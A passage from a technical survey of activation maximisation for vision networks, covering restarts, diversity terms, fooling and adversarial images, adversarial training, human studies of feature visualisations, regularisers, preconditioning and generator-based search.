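If this is right, many apparent maxima may belong to one large connected region, and different starts stop at different places in it. Two details weaken that reading for activation maximisation. First, −log P is almost flat once the network strongly favours a class, so the logit could fall a long way along the path without any visible rise in the loss. The path therefore shows that the region of confidently classified images is connected, but not that the logit stays equally high between the two ends. Second, B and B′ differed by at most 1 to 5 per cent of the brightest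 pixel value in the photograph example. B′ seems to work much like an adversarial example, so the path may not pass through pictures that a person would recognise as the class.

### What restarts can miss

Restarts are easy to run, and a small number will usually find a basin that covers a fair share of the starting images. If the basin covers 10 per cent of them, 20 runs have about an 88 per cent chance of finding it. If it covers 1 per cent, 20 runs have only an 18 per cent chance, and it takes 299 runs to reach a 95 per cent chance.

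*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes four CIFAR-10 images for which 20 restarts of 200 steps each failed to find a successful adversarial change, although an attack with a different objective succeeded. Plots of the loss showed a smooth landscape, but a large part of the permitted region sloped away from the solution, so most starts had a clear slope to follow that led to the wrong place. These four images were chosen because the restarts had failed on them, so they don't show how common the problem is.

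By the same arithmetic, 100,000 runs without an outlier make it unlikely that more than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher maxima may still exist, but claim that gradient-based methods would rarely find them.

Where the search restarts also matters. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts help most attacks, especially against networks trained for robustness. Its attack begins each restart at half the distance between the original photograph and the best adversarial image so far, which concentrates the search where a smaller change might work.

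None of these image experiments used a vision transformer, so they don't show how much the starting image matters for that kind of network. In text, the starting point can matter a great deal. When Thompson and colleagues ran their search repeatedly on one neuron, the final activations varied far more than XDream's did. But their search swaps whole tokens, so the variation may come from the lack of small steps rather than from the network's design.

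### Pushing the results apart

Instead of hoping that different starts will give different pictures, a program can optimise several images at once and reward them for differing. *Feature Visualization* does this with a diversity term. For each image, the program records the response r_i(p) of every channel i in a layer at every position p, and computes

G_ij = Σ_p r_i(p) r_j(p).

The table of these numbers, called a Gram matrix, measures how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same places. The diversity term compares the tables of all the images,

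D = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a·G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖),

where a and b run over the images and G_a·G_b multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Each fraction is 1 if two tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The program maximises the activations plus a multiple of D.

The Gram matrix G sums over positions, so moving a pattern across the image leaves G almost unchanged. Two copies of one pattern in different places would therefore score badly for diversity. A pixel comparison might count them as very different, which would make restarts look more varied than they are.

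The diversity term helped to correct the mistaken view that a unit responding to fur detects dog heads. It also produced several kinds of ball for one higher unit, and images of cats, foxes and car bodies for another. Someone who saw only a cat would badly misjudge what that unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* takes such mixtures as a sign that single units may not be the right parts of a network to interpret.

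The article reports that a diversity term can also add details unrelated to what activates the unit, such as eyes. It can also divide a category unnaturally, for example by failing to separate footballs cleanly from golf or tennis balls.

A linear unit shows how this happens. Among images with norm 1, the unit 2x₁ − x₂ has a single best image, with an activation of 2.24. If a program optimises two images together and subtracts 0.65 times the cosine of the angle between them from their total activation, counting the pair twice as D does, the images settle about 61° apart, each with an activation of 1.92. They look like two different facets, although the unit has only one.

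One check is to remove the diversity term and continue the ascent. In this example, both images return to the same optimum. Images in separate basins would stay apart, but so would two phases of the striped unit. Comparing the images with photographs that excite the unit can help distinguish these cases.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues list several other ways to vary the results, including blocking some paths through the network during backpropagation, maximising two units together, and adding noise at every step. They judge the success of these methods to be limited. They also ask how different the pictures should be and by what measure, which anyone using a diversity term has to decide in advance.

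## Does a higher activation give a more informative image?

Activation maximisation can fail in two ways. In a search failure, the program gets stuck on a plateau or a low peak and returns an image with a much lower activation than was possible. In an objective failure, the program finds a very high activation, but the image means nothing to people.

Comparing the result with photographs helps to tell whether a poor image comes from the search or from the objective. Suppose the best photograph in a collection gives the "banana" logit a value of 30. If the search ends at 8, it has failed, because the collection contains an image with a higher value. If it ends at 300 with something that looks like television static, the objective ranks the static above every photograph in the collection. A better optimiser would return an image that scores at least 300, so it would not return any of those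 photographs. It might find a recognisable picture, but nothing in the objective favours one.

Most of the unrecognisable images that people get from ordinary classifiers appear to result from a poor objective rather than a failed search. In the best-known evidence, searches raised the classifier's confidence to almost 100% without producing a recognisable picture.

### Images that fool a classifier

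Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would assign to a chosen class with high confidence (softmax probability). They had hoped the images would be recognisable. They tested LeNet, a small network that classifies MNIST digits, and AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which uses no gradients. The program stores the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the stored image of any class for which it gets a higher confidence.

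One version of the search randomly changes individual pixel values. In another, a small formula computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. People had already used such formulas to breed recognisable pictures on a website by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, so we know this version can produce them.

| Classifier | How the search changes images | Generations | Median confidence |
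|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Through formulas | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Through formulas | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The pixel-by-pixel search on AlexNet usually reached low confidence mostly because the search itself was poor. Searching over formulas instead reached a median confidence of 88.11 per cent, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs, in a quarter as many generations. The pixel-by-pixel search still found unrecognisable images for 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99 per cent confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on AlexNet's class probabilities and reached 99.99 per cent, again with mostly unrecognisable images.

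They note that one might have expected local optima to prevent the evolutionary search from reaching high confidence. Gradient ascent and random mutation explore the space of images very differently, but they share an objective. When both succeed and both produce unrecognisable pictures, the objective is a more likely cause than the search method.

Many of the pictures contain something related to their class, and a viewer who knows the class can often see the connection. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. Some images repeat one element many times, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the network relies more on local features than on an object's overall structure.

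Some of the images also get the same label from other networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random initial weights gave the same top label to about 64 per cent of the images evolved on either copy. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreed on about 21 per cent of the images evolved on GoogLeNet. Random guesses would agree 0.1 per cent of the time. The images therefore exploit patterns that several networks learn from the same photographs, although both copies of AlexNet were at least 99 per cent confident about only 6 per cent of the images.

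### Even a perfect classifier can reward strange images

The leading explanation that Nguyen and colleagues offer is that a classifier learns to separate classes without learning what images normally look like. It estimates P(c | x), the probability of class c given the image x. To find a typical image of the class, one would need p(x | c), the probability density of images within the class. Bayes' rule connects the two:

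p(x | c) = P(c | x) p(x) / P(c).

The missing factor is p(x), the density of the image among all images. A fooling image can have a very high P(c | x) but a p(x) close to zero.

Suppose that an image is a single number x and that two equally common classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 and +1. The exact probability of the right-hand class is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)).

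At x = 1, the centre of that class, P is 0.88. At x = 10, P is above 0.99999999, although the class's density there is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ times its density at the centre. Gradient ascent on P would increase x indefinitely. The search leaves the region where images occur because P keeps rising outside it, not because of an error in the classifier or the optimiser.

### Starting from a photograph

The same kind of ascent produces an adversarial example when it starts from a photograph and increases the score for a wrong class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that a simple optimisation procedure found such images, which it describes as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around the photograph rarely finds.

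Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trace the problem mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. A linear unit shows why this could matter. Let the unit add up n numbers from an image, each multiplied by a weight of size m that may be positive or negative. If a program changes every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's sum rises by

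εmn.

If the program chooses the direction of each change at random, the sum typically changes by only about

εm√n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 numbers, so following the signs of the gradient is √n ≈ 388 times as effective as making random changes of the same size. This figure is a rough guide, because a deep network is only piecewise linear. Many invisible changes can add up to a large effect, but random sampling will almost never find the right combination. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness is widespread among convolutional networks.

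Fooling images and adversarial examples may look different mainly because they start from different images. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised units in the layer below the class outputs of ordinary networks. They easily found images with high activations, but these tended to look meaningless and often resembled the starting image. An ascent would then end with something like its starting image, whether that was noise or a photograph, because it can reach a high activation without forming an object.

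In another test, Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated photographs and optimised one to reproduce the other's activations in that layer. The optimisation succeeded in nearly matching the activations, but the altered photograph looked almost the same as before.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

The meaningless images often contain fine, regular patterns. *Feature Visualization* attributes them partly to strided convolution and pooling, two common operations that reduce an image's resolution inside a network and can put checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

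A strided convolution moves its filter by more than one pixel at a time. Take a row of seven pixels and a filter that adds up three neighbours and moves by two. It gives three sums:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃,

h₂ = x₃ + x₄ + x₅,

h₃ = x₅ + x₆ + x₇.

The third and fifth pixels each appear in two sums, and the others appear in one. If the objective is h₁ + h₂ + h₃, its gradient is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). Starting from a uniform grey row, gradient ascent brightens the third and fifth pixels twice as fast as the others. In two dimensions, when a 3 by 3 filter moves by two pixels, some pixels appear in one sum, some in two and some in four, so gradient ascent produces a grid pattern.

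Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window, so backpropagation sends the gradient only to that number. If a window contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, a step raises the 0.9 and leaves the rest unchanged. The same number is still the largest at the next step, so an isolated bright dot grows.

The gradient is correct even when it produces these patterns. In the seven-pixel example, the best image with a fixed norm is a multiple of (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1), so the stripes are part of the global optimum and a perfect optimiser would also produce them. In a deep network, where many images reach similar activations, the checkerboards may also influence which of these images the ascent finds. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that nobody fully understands why the patterns form, and adds that a long enough ascent usually also shows some of what the unit actually detects, though the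 fine patterns dominate the image.

### The same ascent on a different network

If the objective is at fault, changing the network should help even when the search stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with fooling images as an extra class. After 15 rounds of this with LeNet, evolution still found new fooling images with 99.99 per cent confidence. For AlexNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, but the images became no clearer. The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the "fooling" class, so it had learned to detect the style of formula-generated images in general.

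Adversarial training has a much larger effect on the images. Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes. They ran gradient ascent with no regulariser, starting from noise or photographs. With the adversarially trained network, the images showed recognisable features, and each unit produced the same kind of feature from different starting images. The same features appeared in the test photographs that most activated that unit.

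Other papers report the same contrast. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), ordinary networks gave images that looked like noise, while adversarially trained ones gave patterns that generally made sense to people, even when training used a single inner step. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that robust classifiers produce meaningful changes to the image, while ordinary classifiers produce imperceptible, meaningless ones.

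The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same strided convolutions and pooling, so checkerboard gradients can't be the whole explanation for unrecognisable images. Adversarial training changes only the weights, and therefore the landscape. The new landscape might also be easier to search, but the change in what high-activation images look like seems more important, because Engstrom and colleagues had no trouble reaching high activations in the ordinary network.

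A two-pixel classifier may help explain why adversarial training has this effect. Suppose the first pixel is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second is only +0.1 or −0.1. An ordinary network might have the weights (1, 10), which make the two pixels equally important. Gradient ascent then changes the faint pixel ten times as fast as the strong one. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2, they can reverse the sign of the faint pixel but not of the strong one, so adversarial training should reduce the faint pixel's weight to zero. Gradient ascent can then raise the score only by changing the strong pixel, which is the one people can see.

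Engstrom and colleagues' matching test supports this account. In the test, a program altered one photograph so that the network's activations would match those for a second photograph. Small changes were enough for a close match in the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network required much larger changes, and the resulting image looked like the second photograph.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used the same idea to generate pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each search started from a random image with roughly the colours and layout of photographs of the class, then maximised the class score within a limited distance of that image. The results had an Inception Score of 259.0, a measure that uses another classifier to reward confident and varied predictions. BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored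 233.1 with slightly larger images, and real training photographs scored 331.9.

BigGAN did much better on a different measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. It scored 7.4, compared with 36.0 for the images from Santurkar and colleagues (lower is better). They suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often also work on other networks and would therefore raise the Inception Score. So a high score from a second network can overstate how realistic an image is. Their classifier was only 45 per cent accurate, so clear optimised images don't imply an accurate network.

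### A peak need not be typical

An image at a peak can be unusual even when the function being maximized is the probability density of images. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Each sequence with about 600 heads is less probable than the all-heads sequence, but there are so many of them that together they have almost all the probability.

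The same thing happens with continuous images. Let each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image follow an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 stands for mid-grey. The density is proportional to

exp(−‖x‖²/2),

so it has a single peak, or mode, at the origin. The most probable image is a uniform grey square.

A sample from this distribution looks nothing like that. Its squared distance from the origin, ‖x‖², is the sum of 150,528 squared numbers, each with an average of 1. The typical distance is therefore

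√150,528 ≈ 388,

with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Nearly all samples lie between 385 and 391 from the origin, and each looks like coloured static. The density at the origin is about exp(75,264) times the density at a typical sample, but the amount of space at distance r grows in proportion to r¹⁵⁰⁵²⁷, which more than makes up for the difference until r reaches 388.

A similar gap appears when a unit adds up many separate features, although photographs don't follow this distribution and an activation isn't a density. Suppose a unit's activation is the number of features present out of 100, and each feature has an independent 10 per cent chance of appearing in a photograph. A typical photograph contains about 10. The image with the highest activation contains all 100, a combination that would occur by chance once in 10¹⁰⁰ photographs. The repeated elements in the fooling images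 may be a mild example of this gap.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for TRIBE v2, a network that predicts human brain activity. They maximised its prediction for the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. A photograph of a face gave a predicted activation of 0.080, while an optimised greyscale image gave 0.339, about four times as much. An optimised colour image gave 0.343, and they attribute part of this activation to fine adversarial texture laid over the face.

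The optimised images contained eyes, noses and mouths, so an image can produce a very high activation and still be recognisable. But the run with the highest activation did not clearly produce the most face-like image. That comparison is based on five runs and a judgement by eye. It suggests that once a search has reached a high activation, the remaining differences in activation may be of little help in choosing which image to look at.

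A higher activation can still help when the search is the problem. In the text searches on Pythia-12B, for example, the runs that revealed little about the neuron were the ones with the lowest activations.

### Do the images help people predict a network?

A recognisable image can still be uninformative, so some researchers have tested whether optimised images help people predict what a network will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet (Inception V1). Some activated the channel very strongly and others very weakly. The participants then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

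With synthetic references, made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, ten participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials. With photographs as references, they chose correctly in 92 ± 2 per cent, and were about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. Without references they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the advantage of photographs, even when people saw only one reference image (73 per cent correct with a photograph and about 65 with a synthetic image). Experts did no better than other participants, and choosing channels with especially clear optimised images made no significant difference.

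Photographs have an advantage in this test because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how networks handle natural images, which is a good answer for many uses. But *Feature Visualization* also recommends optimisation for understanding how a network will behave on different data, and the experiment doesn't test this. The two new photographs also came from opposite extremes of the channel's response, which made the task easier than most real predictions.

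Defenders of optimised images also argue that these images separate causes from correlations, for example by showing whether a unit responds to a dog's eyes or to its whole face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a channel, made two copies of each, and covered a different part of each copy with a square patch. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. If optimised images reveal causes, they should help people pick the copy with the higher activation.

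| References shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 68% ± 4 |
| Photographs, or other alternatives | 66–67% |
| None | 60% ± 3 |

The alternatives included a mixture of optimised images and photographs, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The study tested 323 people recruited online, and two of its authors also took the test and did only slightly better. Two simple rules, including always choosing the copy that kept the main object visible, gave the right answer about 63 per cent of the time without any reference images. Optimised images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did.

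This doesn't refute the argument about causes, because the patterns in an optimised image do cause the activation that the program measures, even in a fooling image. But the argument doesn't establish whether the same patterns cause the activation in a photograph, or whether a person can tell whether they do. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that their patches had a fixed size and shape, so a patch couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered. A more precise test might favour optimised images.

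*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) rates features of large vision networks on how confidently and how accurately people describe them. It gives examples of features that people named confidently but inaccurately, alongside others that they named well, so an interpretation that an image immediately suggests still needs testing.

### What a peak can reveal about the rest of a function

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that optimised images can be completely misleading, which matters to anyone using them to inspect a network that someone else has trained. They altered networks so that activation maximisation produced pictures of their choosing, including the Mona Lisa, while the networks' accuracy on photographs hardly changed. This was possible because the images that occur during optimisation differ from photographs, so a network can process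 them differently.

Such tampering doesn't show that optimised images from ordinary networks are misleading in the same way, so Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered Inception V1 processes photographs and optimised images of the same class. If both kinds of image activate the class output for similar reasons, they should activate similar units in earlier layers. But in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for an optimised crocodile image were no more similar to those for crocodile photographs than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

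The comparison covers all the units in a layer, including those that respond to colour, texture and background. An optimised image with strange colours and several crocodile heads would activate many of these units differently from a photograph, even if its heads affected the class output in the usual way. The result is good evidence that the network processes the two kinds of image differently, but weaker evidence that the visible pattern is irrelevant to how the network processes photographs.

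Geirhos and colleagues also found that 156 channels in ResNet-50 (0.69 per cent) had zero activation for every image in the ImageNet training set. The optimised images for these channels looked much like those for other channels, with no obvious sign that the channels are inactive on such photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues support these experiments with a proof about what an optimised image can reveal in principle. Suppose someone knows where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and its value at both points. The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, no method of using this information to predict the function's value elsewhere can guarantee an error smaller than half the function's range. For example, take two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1. Both rise from a minimum of 0 at the left end to a maximum of 1 at the right end, but one stays near 0 until x =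 0.9, while the other reaches almost 1 by x = 0.1. Knowing the two extremes doesn't help to tell the functions apart, so the safest guess for the value at x = 0.5 is 0.5, which is wrong by about 0.5 for both.

A guarantee has to cover the worst possible function, and feature visualisation may be much more reliable on trained networks. The participants who chose correctly 82 per cent of the time must have learned something from the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues found preliminary evidence that people interpret a unit more easily when its gradient changes direction less at the start of the ascent (a rank correlation of 0.36). They think feature visualisation is still worth pursuing, and suggest designing networks whose structure makes the images more reliable. Most researchers have instead changed the search or its objective, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*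 (2026) warns that hand-designed regularisers may introduce biases of their own.

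## What do regularisers, preconditioning and image generators change in the search?

A program can change plain gradient ascent, x ← x + η∇a, by maximising a different quantity, measuring distance differently, optimising coarse images before fine ones, searching among only some images, or adding noise to its steps.

| What changes | Example | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A penalty R(x) | x ← x + η(∇a − λ∇R) |
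| Distance | Rescaled coordinates, x = Mz | x ← x + ηMMᵀ∇a |
| Order | Small images first | Climb at one size, enlarge, climb again |
| Domain | A generator, x = G(y) | y ← y + ηJᵀ∇a |
| Rule | A prior p(x) and noise ξ | x ← x + ε₁∇log p + ε₂∇log P_c + ε₃ξ |

Nearly all of these changes add some knowledge of what photographs look like to the search, and that knowledge can show up in the resulting picture. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from searching with no regulariser, which produces adversarial images, to searching through real photographs, which returns realistic images that may contain things unrelated to the activation.

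### Penalties, blurring and random transformations

With the penalty R = ½‖x‖², the update becomes

x ← (1 − ηλ)x + η∇a,

so each step fades the image slightly before adding the gradient. In a network without biases, this sets the contrast of the best image but not its pattern, so it can't turn static into a picture.

Total variation, which *Feature Visualization* credits to Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels that alternates between 1 and −1 has the same norm as a row with four pixels at −1 followed by four at 1. But their absolute differences add up to 14 and 2, so the alternating row is penalised more. Squaring the differences gives 28 and 4. The squared version also favours blurred edges, because a gradual ramp from −1 to 1 across the row scores 0.57, compared with 4 for the sharp edge. With absolute differences, both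 score 2.

Another approach is to blur the image at every step. The Fourier transform shows what this does. It writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency (the number of cycles across the image), a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Blurring multiplies the wave of frequency f by a number b_f, which is close to 1 for coarse waves and much smaller for fine ones. If the program blurs the image and then adds the gradient, the wave's coefficient z_f changes by

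z_f ← b_f z_f + ηg_f,

where g_f is the gradient for that wave. If g_f stays constant, z_f settles at ηg_f/(1 − b_f). That is 100ηg_f for a coarse wave with b_f = 0.99, but only 2ηg_f for a fine one with b_f = 0.5. A penalty of ½λ_f z_f² with λ_f = (1 − b_f)/η gives exactly the same update, so blurring amounts to a norm penalty that is stricter for finer waves. It also removes real edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces this problem.

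Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, write operations of this kind in a single form,

x ← r(x) + ∇log P_c(x),

where r can be blurring, shifting or fading. This makes it possible to combine regularisers that have no convenient formula as a penalty.

Random transformations, which replace the activation with its average over altered copies of the image, remove checkerboards particularly well. On a much longer version of the seven-pixel row, the gradient alternates between 1 and 2. If the program shifts the row by one pixel half the time, the average gradient is 1.5 everywhere and the stripes disappear. But they would disappear even if the unit really did detect stripes, so anyone who uses these regularisers is assuming that fine or precisely placed patterns are artefacts.

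### A different measure of distance

Preconditioning changes the direction of each step but keeps the same objective. The program writes the image as x = Mz, where M is an invertible matrix, and takes ordinary gradient steps in z. Each step moves the image by ηMMᵀ∇a, which is a step in the steepest direction under a different measure of distance. Because the objective is the same and M is invertible, the local optima do not move.

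The basins of attraction can change, however. Let u and v be the strengths of a coarse pattern and a fine one, each limited to between 0 and 1, and let a unit's activation be

a = u + v − 2uv.

The activation has two local maxima, at (u, v) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a value of 1. From (0.1, 0.2), ascent with very small steps ends at (0, 1), the fine pattern. If the program instead searches over z₁ and z₂, where u = 2z₁ and v = z₂, the same start leads to (1, 0), the coarse pattern. The factor of 2 enters once in the gradient and again when the program rebuilds the image, so u moves four times as fast for the same gradient with respect to u. This turns the boundary between the basins from the line u = v to the line u − ½ = 2(v − ½).

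*Feature Visualization* uses this idea to favour coarse patterns. In photographs, the magnitude of a wave with frequency f is roughly proportional to 1/f. The program stores a coefficient for each wave and multiplies it by about 1/f when it builds the image, so typical photographs have coefficients of similar size at every frequency. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with 100 cycles changes 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle and an equal gradient. Adam removes most of the effect of the gradient's size on the step, which reduces the ratio to about 100.

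Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. The program measures their covariance matrix C in the training set, factorises it as C = LLᵀ by Cholesky decomposition, and stores colours in coordinates where they are uncorrelated. If g is the gradient with respect to the original colours, the step in those colours is then proportional to Cg. Suppose red and green each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A gradient of (1, 1), which raises both, becomes (1.9, 1.9), while a gradient of (1, −1), which raises red and lowers green, becomes (0.1, −0.1).

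Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps of Adam in these coordinates, with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops off the padding.

The article leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a regulariser by leading the search to different optima. The slow improvement over very long runs suggests that plain ascent might eventually reach the same place, but preconditioning seems to reduce fine patterns even without any other regulariser. Both could be true, because stopping the search early suppresses fine patterns that would still increase the objective. With equal and constant gradients, a wave that moves 10,000 times more slowly than the coarsest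 one travels as far in 2,560 steps as the coarsest one does in about a quarter of a step.

If that is right, fine patterns should return whenever the gradient favours them strongly enough. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found something like this in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. When they used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes, the images had, on average, much more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG.

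Fel and colleagues also tested the Fourier method without the random transformations on FlexiViT, another vision transformer. The images' average logit rose from 3.22 to 12.4, but their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) worsened from 259.0 to 312.5. The transformations made the images more like photographs but greatly reduced the activation, as we would expect from a change of objective.

A less obvious drawback of preconditioning is that it affects which image the search finds when many images reach similar activations. Natural-looking colours in the result may therefore come from the training set's covariance matrix and reveal little about the unit.

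### Adding up images of different sizes

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get a similar effect without a Fourier transform. They write the image as

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)),

where the components P_r are small images with sizes ranging from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224. The program enlarges them all to full size, adds them up, and uses the tanh function to keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. It optimises all the components at once. A uniform change in brightness can come from every component, while a one-pixel checkerboard can come only from the finest ones.

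We can show the effect with two pixels if we ignore the tanh. Let x₁ = c + p₁ and x₂ = c + p₂, where c is a shared component. For the unit a = 2x₁ − x₂, the gradient is 1 for c and (2, −1) for the separate components. A step with η = 0.1 moves the image by (0.3, 0), compared with (0.2, −0.1) under plain ascent. The average brightness rises three times as fast as under plain ascent, while the difference between the pixels grows at the same rate in both cases.

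These experiments target CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of 512 numbers (embeddings) so that a picture and a matching caption get similar lists. The program maximises the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of a caption such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". It takes 100 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.2. Each step averages over 32 copies of the image, with added noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels, and over three CLIP models.

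Fort and Whitaker compare three versions of the method. Optimising the pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding random changes and using several models gave some structure, but only the version with components of different sizes gave a coherent picture. The method takes seconds on one graphics processor and needs no training of its own. They report that some CLIP models worked particularly badly, for no obvious reason.

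Their images have a power spectrum close to 1/f², like photographs. They take this as evidence that the method guides the search towards natural images. That seems fair, but the sum of components favours coarse patterns anyway, so the spectrum may reveal little about what CLIP has learned. Some of the style also comes from the captions. For one set of pictures, they added a phrase about "volumetric lighting" and gave "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, because the caption otherwise tends to appear as text in the image.

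### Coarse images first

DeepDream also works at several sizes, but one after another. It runs gradient ascent on a small version of the image, enlarges the result and continues from there. *Feature Visualization* credits Mordvintsev and others with introducing this method in 2015.

The idea resembles graduated optimisation, which first climbs a smoothed version of the landscape and then uses the result as a starting point on the original. The two-peak landscape shows why this can help. Averaging its height over random shifts of x with a standard deviation of 2 gives

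⅓[exp(−(x + 2)²/9) + 2 exp(−(x − 2)²/9)].

This function has only one peak, near x = 1.55. A search from x = −1, which got stuck on the lower peak of the original, now climbs to 1.55. From there, ascent on the original function leads to the higher peak at 2. Smoothing also removes the plateau, so the slope at x = 6 steepens from about −0.000002 to −0.10.

Smoothing can also lead the search to the lower peak. If the higher peak is made ten times narrower, becoming 2 exp(−100(x − 2)²), the same averaging reduces its height to about 0.07 and the broad peak's to 0.33, so the search ends near −2. This could be an advantage for images if the highest peaks are narrow and adversarial while the recognisable ones are broad.

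The comparison isn't exact, because starting with a small image restricts the search to smooth images at first, rather than averaging the objective. The program therefore settles the layout while the image contains little detail, and the image for a unit that responds only to fine texture may include unnecessary large shapes.

### Searching a generator's images

A stronger restriction is to search only the images that a generator can produce, as XDream does. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) did this by gradient ascent on y, the 4,096-number code that a generator G takes as input. Other researchers had trained G to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, while a second network was trained to distinguish G's images from real ones.

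Both the generator and the network under study stay frozen. The program backpropagates through both and changes only the code,

y ← y + ηJᵀ∇a(G(y)),

where J contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. It also applies a small penalty of 0.005‖y‖ and keeps each number within a range based on the codes of real photographs.

Unlike preconditioning, a generator can change where the optima are. For example, if a unit computes a = 2x₁ − x₂ and the generator draws only images of the form (y, 2y), every image it draws gives an activation of zero. The search is then on a plateau, although the gradient with respect to the pixels is (2, −1).

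The pictures were far more realistic than earlier ones. To test how much of that realism came from the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks on 2,000 classes each. They left the photographs in half the classes unchanged. In the other half, they shuffled the quarters of each image for one network, swapped the colour channels for another and blurred the images for the third. For the altered classes, the same generator as before produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details.

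This is good evidence that the generator doesn't impose ordinary layouts and colours on every unit, but it can't rule out smaller additions, such as feathers the generator always draws on a bird-shaped object. Image quality also fell when the network under study was less like CaffeNet. It was lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for ResNet-50. A poor picture of a unit in ResNet-50 might therefore reflect the unit or a bad match between the network and the generator.

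Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was. They chose the step size, number of steps and penalty that gave what they judged to be the best pictures, so their judgement also shaped the results.

### Fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues wanted a restriction that doesn't depend on a second network. Their method, MACO, sets the magnitude of each wave to its average in ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases φ:

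x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}), φ ← φ + η ∂a/∂φ,

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and r is the list of fixed magnitudes. They chose to fix the magnitudes because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The norm of the image is also fixed, since it depends only on the magnitudes, so the search can't simply raise the contrast.

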